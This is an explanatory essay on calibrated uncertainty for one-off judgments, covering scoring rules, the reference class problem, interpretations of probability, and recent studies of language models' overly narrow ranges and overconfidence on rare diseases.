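# Calibrated uncertainty in AI judgments about one-off cases with few comparables

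## What makes uncertainty about a single case honest?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives to claims and how often those claims turn out true. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is easy to check for an AI system that answers thousands of similar questions, because anyone can group the answers by stated confidence and count how many were right. The idea is hard to apply when a system prices a building unlike anything else on the market, or suggests a diagnosis few doctors have ever made. The system can still attach a number to its uncertainty, but with so few similar cases to count, it is hard to say what would make that number honest.

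Uncertainty about a single case is usually stated as a probability or a range. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance that a building sells for more than its valuation. A range, which statisticians call a "prediction interval", has a lower end, an upper end and a nominal level. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and the nominal level is the coverage the forecaster claims. Ranges with a nominal level of 90% should therefore contain the true value nine times in ten.

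An invented example makes this concrete. An AI valuation system puts a converted lighthouse at 1.0 million. Lighthouses seldom sell, and the system has only eight comparables: past cases with a known outcome, similar enough in somebody's judgment to inform the present case. For each of the eight, divide the price that the buyer paid by the estimate that the system had given:

0.72, 0.85, 0.93, 0.98, 1.04, 1.12, 1.31, 1.60

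A ratio of 1.31 means the buyer paid 31% more than the estimate. The middle of the list is close to 1, so the system doesn't obviously estimate too high or too low. But half of its estimates were off by 15% or more, and one was off by 60%. What range should it put around 1.0 million, and what would "90%" on that range mean for a building that will sell once?

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

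Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose a colleague says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains on 10% and 50% of those days respectively. She is equally calibrated and far more useful. The colleague's forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated (for ranges, narrower). Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that climatological forecasts, which restate the historical record for the date, are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

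Sharpness alone is even less useful, since it depends only on the forecasts and not on what happens. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out that a forecast with all its probability on a single point is perfectly sharp but likely to be badly calibrated. Forecasters therefore try to make their forecasts as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated.

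Width is also a slightly unreliable measure of sharpness. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports a result by Jordan that central ranges can get wider, on average, as the forecaster learns more. In a made-up example, 9 in 100 old buildings have a hidden fault that halves the price, and prices otherwise vary little. A central 80% range leaves out the lowest 10% of outcomes, so it can exclude the halved prices. A surveyor then learns to separate the half of the buildings that are certainly sound from the half in which the chance of a fault is 18%. For the risky half, an 80% range has to stretch down to the halved price, so the surveyor's ranges are now wider on average, even though the surveyor knows more.

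To judge calibration and sharpness together, statisticians use proper scoring rules. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report costs them something. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For an event with forecast probability $p$, and an outcome $y$ that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, his score is

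$$S_{\text{Brier}} = (p - y)^2.$$

Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ but reports $p$. Her expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. The plain distance $|p - y|$ rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as sensible as a penalty. With the same belief, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

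The logarithmic score looks only at the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the density) that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

$$S_{\log} = -\log p(y).$$

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they treat big mistakes very differently. If an event fails to happen after a forecast of 99%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the logarithmic score as severe on overconfidence, and the Brier score as about equally hard on overconfidence and underconfidence. The choice of score matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

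For ranges there is the interval score, often called the Winkler score. Let the range run from $l$ to $u$, let its nominal level be $1 - \alpha$, and let $x$ be the true value. The penalty is

$$S_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x < l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(x - u)\,\mathbf{1}\{x > u\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. So the forecaster pays for width every time, and pays extra for a miss in proportion to its size. The higher the nominal level, the more a miss costs.

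Suppose one 80% range for the lighthouse runs from 0.9 to 1.2 million and another from 0.7 to 1.7 million. Here $\alpha$ is 0.2, and each million by which the price falls outside a range adds 10 to its score. If the lighthouse sells for 1.12 million, the narrow range scores 0.3 and the wide one 1.0. If it sells for 1.31 million, the narrow range scores 0.3 + 10 × 0.11 = 1.4, and the wide one still scores 1.0. Averaged over all eight past ratios, the narrow range scores about 1.23 and the wide one 1.0, though this comparison slightly favors the wide range because whoever chose its ends had already seen the ratios. The narrow range contains only four of the eight, far short of 80%, but a single sale at 1.12 million would make it look like the better forecast.

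Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show how much we can miss by counting coverage. They generated a series whose volatility changes from step to step in a known way, and set 95% ranges for the next value by three rules, 100,000 times each. The scores below are their published figures with the sign reversed, so they are penalties.

| Rule for the 95% range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
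|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Use the same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Make the average width as small as 95% coverage permits | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The three rules have the same coverage, and the last has the smallest average width. But it achieves that width by shrinking the range to a single point exactly when the next value is most uncertain, and it makes up the lost coverage on easy steps. The lighthouse raises the same concern, because a valuation system could have excellent coverage over a year of mostly ordinary houses and still give far too narrow ranges for the few odd buildings among them.

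A proper score gives the forecaster a reason to report her sincere belief, but it doesn't ensure that the belief is well founded. Scores from different sets of cases are also hard to compare. A system that appraises lighthouses will score worse than one that appraises identical flats, even if it handles its uncertainty better.

### What one outcome can show

Three days after announcing Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, President Obama told an interviewer that the evidence of bin Laden's presence in the house had left "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was in the house, and Dawid (2014) asks in *On Individual Risk* whether that outcome justified the 55% in any sense. It is hard to see how it could have, since an adviser who had said 90% would have scored better, even if that adviser said 90% about everything.

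If a system gives an event a 70% probability and the event does not happen, the system had already given that outcome a 30% probability. The outcome is still weak evidence against the system. Compared with a rival who gave the event 40%, and so gave the failure 60%, it shifts the odds by a factor of two in the rival's favour, which is not enough reason to dismiss a forecaster. One outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%. Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together, so calling one forecast "well calibrated" is at best shorthand for a claim about the method behind it.

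People have tried to get around this by putting error bars on the individual probability, and Dawid criticizes one such attempt. Hart and colleagues, writing in 2007 about tools that estimate whether a person will become violent, imagined a card game in which the player wins 75% of deals. Their 95% interval for the share of wins was 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% over 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid points out that the share of wins in a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so an interval is the wrong way to describe it. Because everyone knows what is in the deck, 75% fully expresses the player's uncertainty about the next card, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the chances for a patient who might become violent, or for a lighthouse.

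### Which class does the case belong to?

The obvious way to estimate how likely an outcome is in a single case is to look at how often it occurs in similar cases. The set of cases used for this is called a reference class, and every case belongs to many such sets. John Venn illustrated the difficulty in 1876 with John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and the chance that he will live to sixty-one. Smith is an Englishman, a man of fifty and a consumptive, and people in these classes die at different rates. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

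The problem has practical consequences in medicine and law. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetics company, which gave "up to 87%" as the risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. A figure for a group had become an estimate for one woman. An American court faced a similar question when it had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler, Charles Shonubi, had carried on seven earlier trips when he wasn't caught. The prosecution used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. Lawyers and philosophers have argued ever since about whether that was the right comparison group.

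For valuations, the philosopher James Franklin has proposed that a feature is relevant if prices vary with it (the number of bathrooms, but not the owner's eye colour), and that the ideal class contains every case that shares all the relevant features of the one being valued. This is good advice when there are many sales. For the lighthouse, the class would be converted towers on the same stretch of coast, in the same condition and with the same access, and it probably contains only the lighthouse itself. Eight sales are also too few to show which features prices vary with.

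Reichenbach's rule runs into the same wall, because "narrowest" and "reliable" pull against each other. A narrower class fits the case better and holds fewer members. Some arithmetic gives a feel for the exchange rate. Four of the eight comparables sold above the estimate, so they suggest a 50% chance that the lighthouse will too. If the true frequency in that class is 50%, a sample of eight has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 8}$, or about 18 percentage points. A broad class with 800 sales would have a standard error of under 2 points. The broad class therefore gives the better estimate, in terms of expected squared error, unless its own frequency differs from that of the narrow class by nearly 18 points. That is a lot of dissimilarity to put up with, and it is why a valuer with few sales cannot simply insist on the closest matches. (Comparables can also count with unequal weights,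 which softens the choice.)

Having many predictions helps resolve disagreements between models. Suppose two valuation models give very different chances of an above-estimate sale for thousands of buildings. The buildings for which one model gives the higher chance form a reference class, and the sales in that class are bound to contradict at least one of the models. Someone can then correct that model and repeat the comparison. Eight sales are too few for this test, so two systems can disagree about the lighthouse indefinitely, each relying on a reasonable reference class.

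Planners nevertheless use reference classes in practice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who estimate a project's cost or duration by thinking through its particular steps (the "inside view") tend to be too optimistic. Reference class forecasting takes the "outside view" by finding the distribution of outcomes for a class of similar past projects and placing the new project in it. An early application, in 2004, concerned a tram line in Edinburgh with a planned cost of £320 million. Past projects suggested an even chance of staying under £357 million and an 80% chance of staying under £400 million. The tram opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. This result alone doesn't refute the forecast, since one project in five should exceed an 80% limit, and the reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low for a project at such an early stage.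 The outside view moved the estimate in the right direction, but it didn't settle how far to trust the reference class.

### What a single-case probability could be

So far we have assumed that there is such a thing as the probability that this lighthouse sells above 1.0 million. Philosophers disagree about whether there is, and their answers lead to different standards of honesty.

On the frequentist view, a probability is a relative frequency in a class of cases. This makes probabilities easy to check but doesn't work for single cases. A fair coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, and a class of eight sales can only yield multiples of one eighth. Some frequentists, including Richard von Mises, use the frequency in an infinite sequence of trials instead. Von Mises accepted the consequence that "probability of death", said of one person, "has no meaning at all for us".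 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* replies that by his own standard the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, since a million is also finite. A strict frequentist would have to say that the valuation system can be honest only about its method's record.

Propensity theorists hold that probability is a physical tendency of a situation, as a radium atom has a tendency to decay within a given time. In the single-case version of the theory, the tendency exists even if the situation never recurs, so the theory can apply to the lighthouse. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test a claim about such a tendency. Paul Humphreys described another weakness in 1985, which medical diagnosis illustrates. A doctor wants to know the probability that a patient who tested positive is sick. A sick patient may well have a tendency to test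 positive, but it makes little sense to say that a positive result has a tendency to have come from a sick patient, because causes do not run in that direction.

Subjective Bayesians take the probability to be a person's degree of belief, which they commonly measure by the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet on the event. (Some allow a range of prices.) Single cases then pose no problem, because anyone can price a bet on the lighthouse, and proper scoring rules are one way to elicit that price. Rationality requires the prices to obey the laws of probability. If they don't, a clever opponent can put together a set of bets on which the holder loses whatever happens. The main objection is that this requires very little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person could be certain that the sentence you are reading rules the universe and still satisfy every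 requirement. Similarly, a system could put 99% on a sale price between 0.99 and 1.01 million and be perfectly coherent, even with eight comparables in front of it that suggest otherwise.

Most people therefore want beliefs to match frequencies as well, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this argument against a proposal to treat the probabilities in medicine as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Under that proposal, the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape the belief. Alan Hájek had argued more generally in 2007 that every interpretation of probability faces some form of the problem. In his view, the versions that seem to escape it put so few constraints on probabilities that it becomes unclear why anyone should be guided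 by them.

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 provides the most useful link between belief and frequency. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in any order, so that the new case is not special. De Finetti proved, for an indefinitely long series of yes-or-no outcomes, that anyone who regards the cases as exchangeable must also believe that the outcomes have a long-run frequency and, on learning that frequency, must use it as the probability for each case. Dawid stresses that exchangeability is a modest condition, because the cases can differ as long as the person judging them has no information that would tell them apart in a relevant way.

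The condition can also hold in several ways at once, and new information can undo it. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Someone who knows nothing particular about the students or the exams could estimate Karl's risk of failing from his failure rate across all his other exams, or from the failure rate of all the other students in statistics. Each figure is legitimate given the information behind it, but the two will usually differ, and Dawid finds it far from obvious how to combine them. An honest probability for Karl therefore has to come with a statement of what it takes into account. The same goes for the lighthouse. Using the eight ratios as a guide to the ninth means judging that nothing relevant sets the lighthouse apart from the other buildings, and a surveyor's note about damp in the tower would undo that judgment.

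## Do models' stated ranges contain the truth as often as claimed?

The quickest way to get a range for the lighthouse is to ask a language model for one. A single sale can't show whether the model's stated confidence was justified, but researchers can ask the same model hundreds of questions and count how many of its ranges contain the true value. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, using quantities the model had to estimate because it couldn't look them up. Whenever they asked for a particular confidence level, the share of ranges containing the true value fell below it, by anywhere from about ten percentage points to more than eighty.

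### Coverage in four experiments

Fermi questions ask for the rough size of something that nobody has measured, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 such questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The answer key gives only the power of ten, and the models had to state both ends of their range as whole powers of ten. For three small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time on average.

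The requested level made hardly any difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Somebody who asks for 99% to be on the safe side therefore gets about the same protection as somebody who asks for 90%. (The format may explain a little of this, since a model could only widen its range by a factor of ten at a time.)

Larger and newer models did worse on a different kind of question. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They drew 100 questions from each of four datasets, on personality, American health, health around the world, and jobs and pay. They computed the answers themselves from the data so that a model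 couldn't have memorized a published figure. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

Models did better at forecasting numbers in the news. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, generated 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of that year's shortfall in the silver supply. They used only models with a training cutoff before September 2025 and let them search an archive of about 320,000 earlier news articles. Ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time did so between 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For most models, coverage was above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but below 65% for answers above 100,000, where several models fell below 50%. A price of one million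 would be in the group with the lowest coverage, and it is unclear whether asking for the price in millions would raise coverage to the level seen for answers between 1 and 10.

Models released since mid-2026 still give ranges that are too narrow, at least when they analyze data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave invented datasets to twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and asked how much a change in one variable would shift another. The models, which could write and run code, gave 2,231 ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so 39% of the time. The figure was 79% when the data contained the relevant variables directly, and 29% when the models had to reconstruct some of them from very noisy measurements. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 46% of the time.

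| Experiment | Quantity | What the model could use | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | The question alone | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | The question alone | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in future news | A news archive | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Leban and colleagues | Effects of one variable on another | Data and code | 95% | 39% overall |

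### Why the figures differ so much

Two of these experiments tested Claude Opus 4.5, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the task. On population statistics, its 95% ranges contained the truth about 43% of the time. On news forecasts, with a short background text but no search, its 90% ranges contained the truth 65% to 73% of the time. Coverage was much higher on the forecasts even though the stated confidence was lower, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

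On news questions, a model can often start from a known number. One published example is how many deaths in the crash of Air India Flight 171 would be confirmed by October 2025. The plane crashed in June, and the news archive ran to the end of August, so a model with search could find a nearly final count. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that need only factual recall, but this one seems fairly close to a look-up. On the population statistics, the model has no such starting point and also has to guess what the questioner means by "extremely high". Fermi questions give models a different advantage, because a range from $10^5$ to $10^7$ looks modest even though it spans a factor of a hundred. That may be why small, older models had better coverage on them than much stronger models had on percentages.

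The lighthouse has something in common with both, because a model can start from the prices of ordinary houses nearby, but nobody has published a figure close to the answer.

Coverage also varies with a model's size and age. Hobor and colleagues found 43% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the news forecasts, newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors from the same company. FermiEval's 65% is therefore a poor guide to a current model's coverage on the same questions, and none of these results establish the newest models' coverage when they state a range from memory. Leban and colleagues' results concern ranges that models computed from data, which is a different skill.

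### When random ranges do better

The worst result comes from Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would recover networks of cause and effect from 13 datasets, on four measures. To get the true averages, they ran each algorithm 100 times on each dataset. The models' ranges contained the true average 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. Seven of the models did clearly worse than random, and the eighth, Claude Opus 4.6, did about as well as random ranges, at 39.4%.

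The 15.9% doesn't measure a failure to meet any particular claim, because only one of the three prompts asked for a range that captures 95% of outcomes. The other two asked for "performance ranges" without naming a level, and the researchers averaged the ends of the three ranges before counting.

The comparison with random ranges also ignores width. Two points picked at random between 0 and 1 lie a third of the scale apart on average, and the range between them has an even chance of containing 0.5. Random ranges therefore get much of their coverage from being wide. An interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, would have made the comparison fairer.

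The remaining evidence still suggests that models don't widen their ranges enough for unfamiliar cases. The researchers built four of the networks themselves, so no published results for them existed. Coverage on these fell from 20.3% for the smallest, with 12 variables, to 6.2% for the largest, with 60. The models gave wider ranges for the larger networks, but some of that widening is automatic, because one of the four measures counts wrong connections and a larger network has room for more of them.

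### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

A range can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because its center is too far off. Leban and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they knew the true effects. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow. The typical range in this group would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect.

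Records of the models' code suggest why. The models nearly always computed a range with a standard method, either a textbook formula or repeated resampling of the data. These methods measure how much the estimate would vary with a different sample, assuming that the analysis is right. They leave out the uncertainty about which analysis to use. On one task with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it as 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs, depending on how it adjusted for a third variable. Similarly, a range for the lighthouse computed from the spread of the eight ratios leaves out the uncertainty about whether those were the right eight buildings.

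When models estimated population statistics, their ranges were often centered too far from the true value. On the American health questions, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low figures when they are uncertain how common a condition is. Ranges around such estimates have to be very wide to include the true value, and anyone who acts on the central estimate is misled even if the ranges contain the true value as often as claimed.

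### Why asking for more confidence changes so little

Epstein and colleagues have a hypothesis about the flat coverage in FermiEval, which they call the "perception tunnel". Suppose that the model's knowledge implies a distribution $F$ for the answer. Each time somebody asks, the model works with only a slice of $F$ that holds a share $\beta$ of the probability, and it treats this slice as the whole. The position of the slice varies at random from one asking to the next. If the nominal level is $1-\alpha$, the model cuts off $\alpha/2$ of the slice at each end and reports what is left. The reported range then holds

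$$\beta(1-\alpha)$$

of the probability under $F$. With $\beta = 0.65$, this gives 58.5% at a nominal 90%, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. Coverage can never rise above 65%, whatever level the user requests. GPT-4o-mini's actual figures were 63%, 59% and 64%.

The fit is decent, but a model that gave ranges of its usual width, whatever level was requested, would produce much the same numbers. Another part of the experiment provides better evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single power of ten instead of a range, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Ranges built from these probabilities had coverage of 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. So the model's probabilities were spread more widely than its stated ranges suggested, as the hypothesis predicts. Coverage at the top level was still far from 99%, and at the 90% level the ranges' extra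 width worsened the interval score more than their higher coverage improved it. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the other two companies didn't provide enough of them.

The three stronger models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 95% widened their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level.

If the tunnel hypothesis is right, you can recover the 90% range of $F$ by asking the same question many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. With $\beta = 0.65$, the lower ends would fall evenly between roughly the 3rd and the 38th percentile of $F$, and their 5th percentile would be exactly the 5th percentile of $F$. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any $\beta$, given enough repetitions. But $F$ may itself be wrong, and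 this method can't correct that.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that averaging thirty of a model's answers to the same question reduced the error by only 1.7%. They collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi questions from 15 open models and split each answer's error into a part shared by all of that model's answers to the question and a part that varied between answers. For the typical model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variance on their main set of questions and 89% on the Science Olympiad questions that FermiEval also uses.

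They asked for single estimates rather than ranges, so they didn't test the remedy directly. Their result also doesn't refute the hypothesis, because each question has one true answer, and even a forecaster with a perfectly calibrated $F$ would make much the same error every time she answered it.

The result does undermine the simpler idea of treating the scatter of repeated answers as the model's uncertainty. If 90.6% of the variance is common, the typical scatter is only $\sqrt{0.094/0.906}$, or about a third, of the typical common error. With bell-shaped errors, a 90% range based on the scatter would contain the truth only about 40% of the time. The scatter is even less informative when copies of a model discuss their answers. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers 93% closer together but barely changed the common error, so ten copies that agree on a price for the lighthouse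 are not much more reliable than one.

### More reasoning, more searching

Hobor and colleagues tested whether more reasoning improves models' ranges by comparing three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes out before answering. Across all the reasoning models, higher effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage. The comparison is imperfect because some models left more questions unanswered at low effort. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but gave usable answers to all of them at high effort, and the ones it did answer at low effort were probably easier.

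More reasoning effort helped somewhat with news forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 65% of the time at low effort and 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78%. Effort may have helped here because the models had a background text to reason from. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as how common a condition is.

Letting models search also had mixed effects. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions per dataset, the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates rose by 140% with web search, and that of Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but that could be chance. The trial did not measure how often the models' ranges contained the truth. In the news forecasts, searching the archive generally improved the ranges, most of all for the weaker open models.

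A plausible reason is that the archive often contained something close to the answer, while the web contained only figures that resembled it. A search about the lighthouse would probably be like the web trial and turn up asking prices for other lighthouses in other places and years. Extra searching can also be a sign that a range is unreliable. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, presumably because models searched more on hard questions.

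One easy way to improve coverage is to specify a confidence level in the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for ranges without specifying one, the ranges contained the true value 68% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for 90% confidence raised both figures by about seven percentage points.

### Widening the ranges afterwards

Because the ranges are too narrow on average, one can measure the shortfall and widen them to match. Two of the groups did this with conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to set the width of its ranges.

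Epstein and colleagues used 500 of their questions as the calibration set. For each one, they measured how far the answer lay outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. They then found the distance needed to cover the desired share of these questions, and moved both ends of every new range outwards by that distance. On the other 500 questions, coverage came close to the nominal level for all three models. The ranges were wider, but the average interval score still improved by 25% at a nominal 90% and by 59% at 99%, because the score had penalised misses so heavily.

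Hobor and colleagues couldn't add a fixed distance, since some of their answers were percentages and others were salaries. They multiplied each range's own width instead. For every combination of model, effort and dataset, they used 30% of the answers to find the multiplier and the rest to test it. Coverage rose to nearly 95% in most groups. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as a two- to fivefold widening. (Their formula as printed implies twice that, because it extends the range by the multiplied full width on each side of the estimate.)

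For both repairs, the researchers learned the correction from questions in the same benchmark as the ones they applied it to, written in the same style and answered by the same model. Someone valuing the lighthouse has no such set of questions with known answers. She could borrow a multiplier from elsewhere, but a multiplier of 2 would leave the range much too narrow if the right one is 5, and she can't tell from the lighthouse's file which is right. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases with known answers for each model and subject, and the lighthouse has eight comparables.

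A correction can also stop working when the questions stay the same and only the model's settings change, such as numerical precision or sampling temperature. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), four small open models answered multiple-choice questions with sets of possible answers, meant to include the right one 70% of the time. When the calibration data came from a model running with the same settings, coverage was within about two percentage points of the target. When the settings differed, it fell short by 15 to 22 points on average. A valuation firm that fits a correction to its system would have to refit it whenever the settings change, and would need past sales each time.

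## Does thin data make models overconfident?

There are three reasons to expect a model to be more overconfident about the price of a lighthouse than about the price of an ordinary house. The model has probably read very little about lighthouse sales, lighthouses are hard for both people and models to price, and the prompt may leave out something important, such as damp in the tower. "Thin data" can mean any of these, and each leads to different predictions.

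If rarity causes overconfidence, a model should be more overconfident about rare subjects than about common ones, even when it answers both equally well. If difficulty causes it, hard questions about common subjects should produce as much overconfidence as questions about rare subjects that the model answers equally well. If missing information causes it, deleting facts from a prompt should reduce accuracy more than confidence, even for a common subject. These predictions are hard to test separately because rare cases are usually difficult too.

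### Rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested language models on the records of 2,000 real patients. Each record lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. The models saw only the findings and gave up to five possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. The researchers compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, with less rare ones.

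| System | First diagnosis right, less rare diseases | First diagnosis right, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Conventional program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The eight small models in the study's main group could run on a hospital's own computers. None of them was right more than 4.6% of the time on ultra-rare diseases, though seven were right 33% to 41% of the time on the less rare ones. The far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept much more of its accuracy, but it gave no usable answer for about a tenth of the ultra-rare cases, and those unanswered cases were harder than average.

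Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy fell from about 41% on the less rare diseases to about 4% on the ultra-rare ones, but its stated confidence did not fall to match. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply an average confidence of very roughly 80% in both groups.

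Even so, the model's confidence separated its better answers from its worse ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC would be 0.5. On ultra-rare diseases it was 0.905 for Qwen's 32B model and 0.777 for its 14B model, but close to 0.5 for two smaller models. These figures are imprecise because there were only a few dozen right answers to rank. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly overconfident, for example if it gives 95% to its right answers and 75% to its wrong ones, but nearly all of its answers are wrong.

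How confidence is measured matters too. For the same 32B model, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the log-probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. This measure had an AUROC of 0.36 on ultra-rare diseases, which means wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

### What good ranking cannot fix

If a model ranks its answers well, a hospital could accept only the most confident ones and send the other cases to a specialist. Jiang and colleagues use a simple counting argument to show when this can't work. Suppose there are $N$ cases, the model's first answer is right in a share $p$ of them, and the hospital accepts the answers for a share $c$. It accepts $cN$ answers. At most $pN$ of these can be right, because the model has no other right answers to offer. Hence

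$$\text{accuracy on the accepted answers} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B on ultra-rare diseases, $p$ is 4.3%. If the hospital accepts a tenth of the model's answers, at most 43% of those can be right, even if the model is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. The most confident tenth was actually right about a quarter of the time, even with ties in confidence broken in the model's favor.

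A model can be well calibrated despite this ceiling on selection. If the model assigned 4% confidence to every ultra-rare diagnosis, it would be almost perfectly calibrated but no more useful. Rescaling can correct the stated confidence without producing any more right answers. To get 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases, the hospital needs a model with $p$ of at least 5%, which rules out all eight small models. Only four are ruled out if the right diagnosis can appear anywhere among the five.

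A high ceiling doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. When Llama-3.1-8B answers only the 2% to 3% of cases where it is most confident, the ceiling is 100% but its accuracy is about 11%.

The same arithmetic applies to valuations. Suppose a system values one in twenty unusual buildings to within 10% of the sale price. If a confidence score is used to select a tenth of those buildings, at most half of the selected valuations can be that accurate.

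### Rare among people or rare in the training text?

Jiang and colleagues grouped diseases by how many people have them, which is only a proxy for how often the diseases appear in a model's training data, since some rare diseases are well known. A few well-known diseases also make up much of the less rare group, with neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounting for 35% of its cases. When the researchers gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy dropped by a factor of about 2 to 6 instead of 9 to 25.

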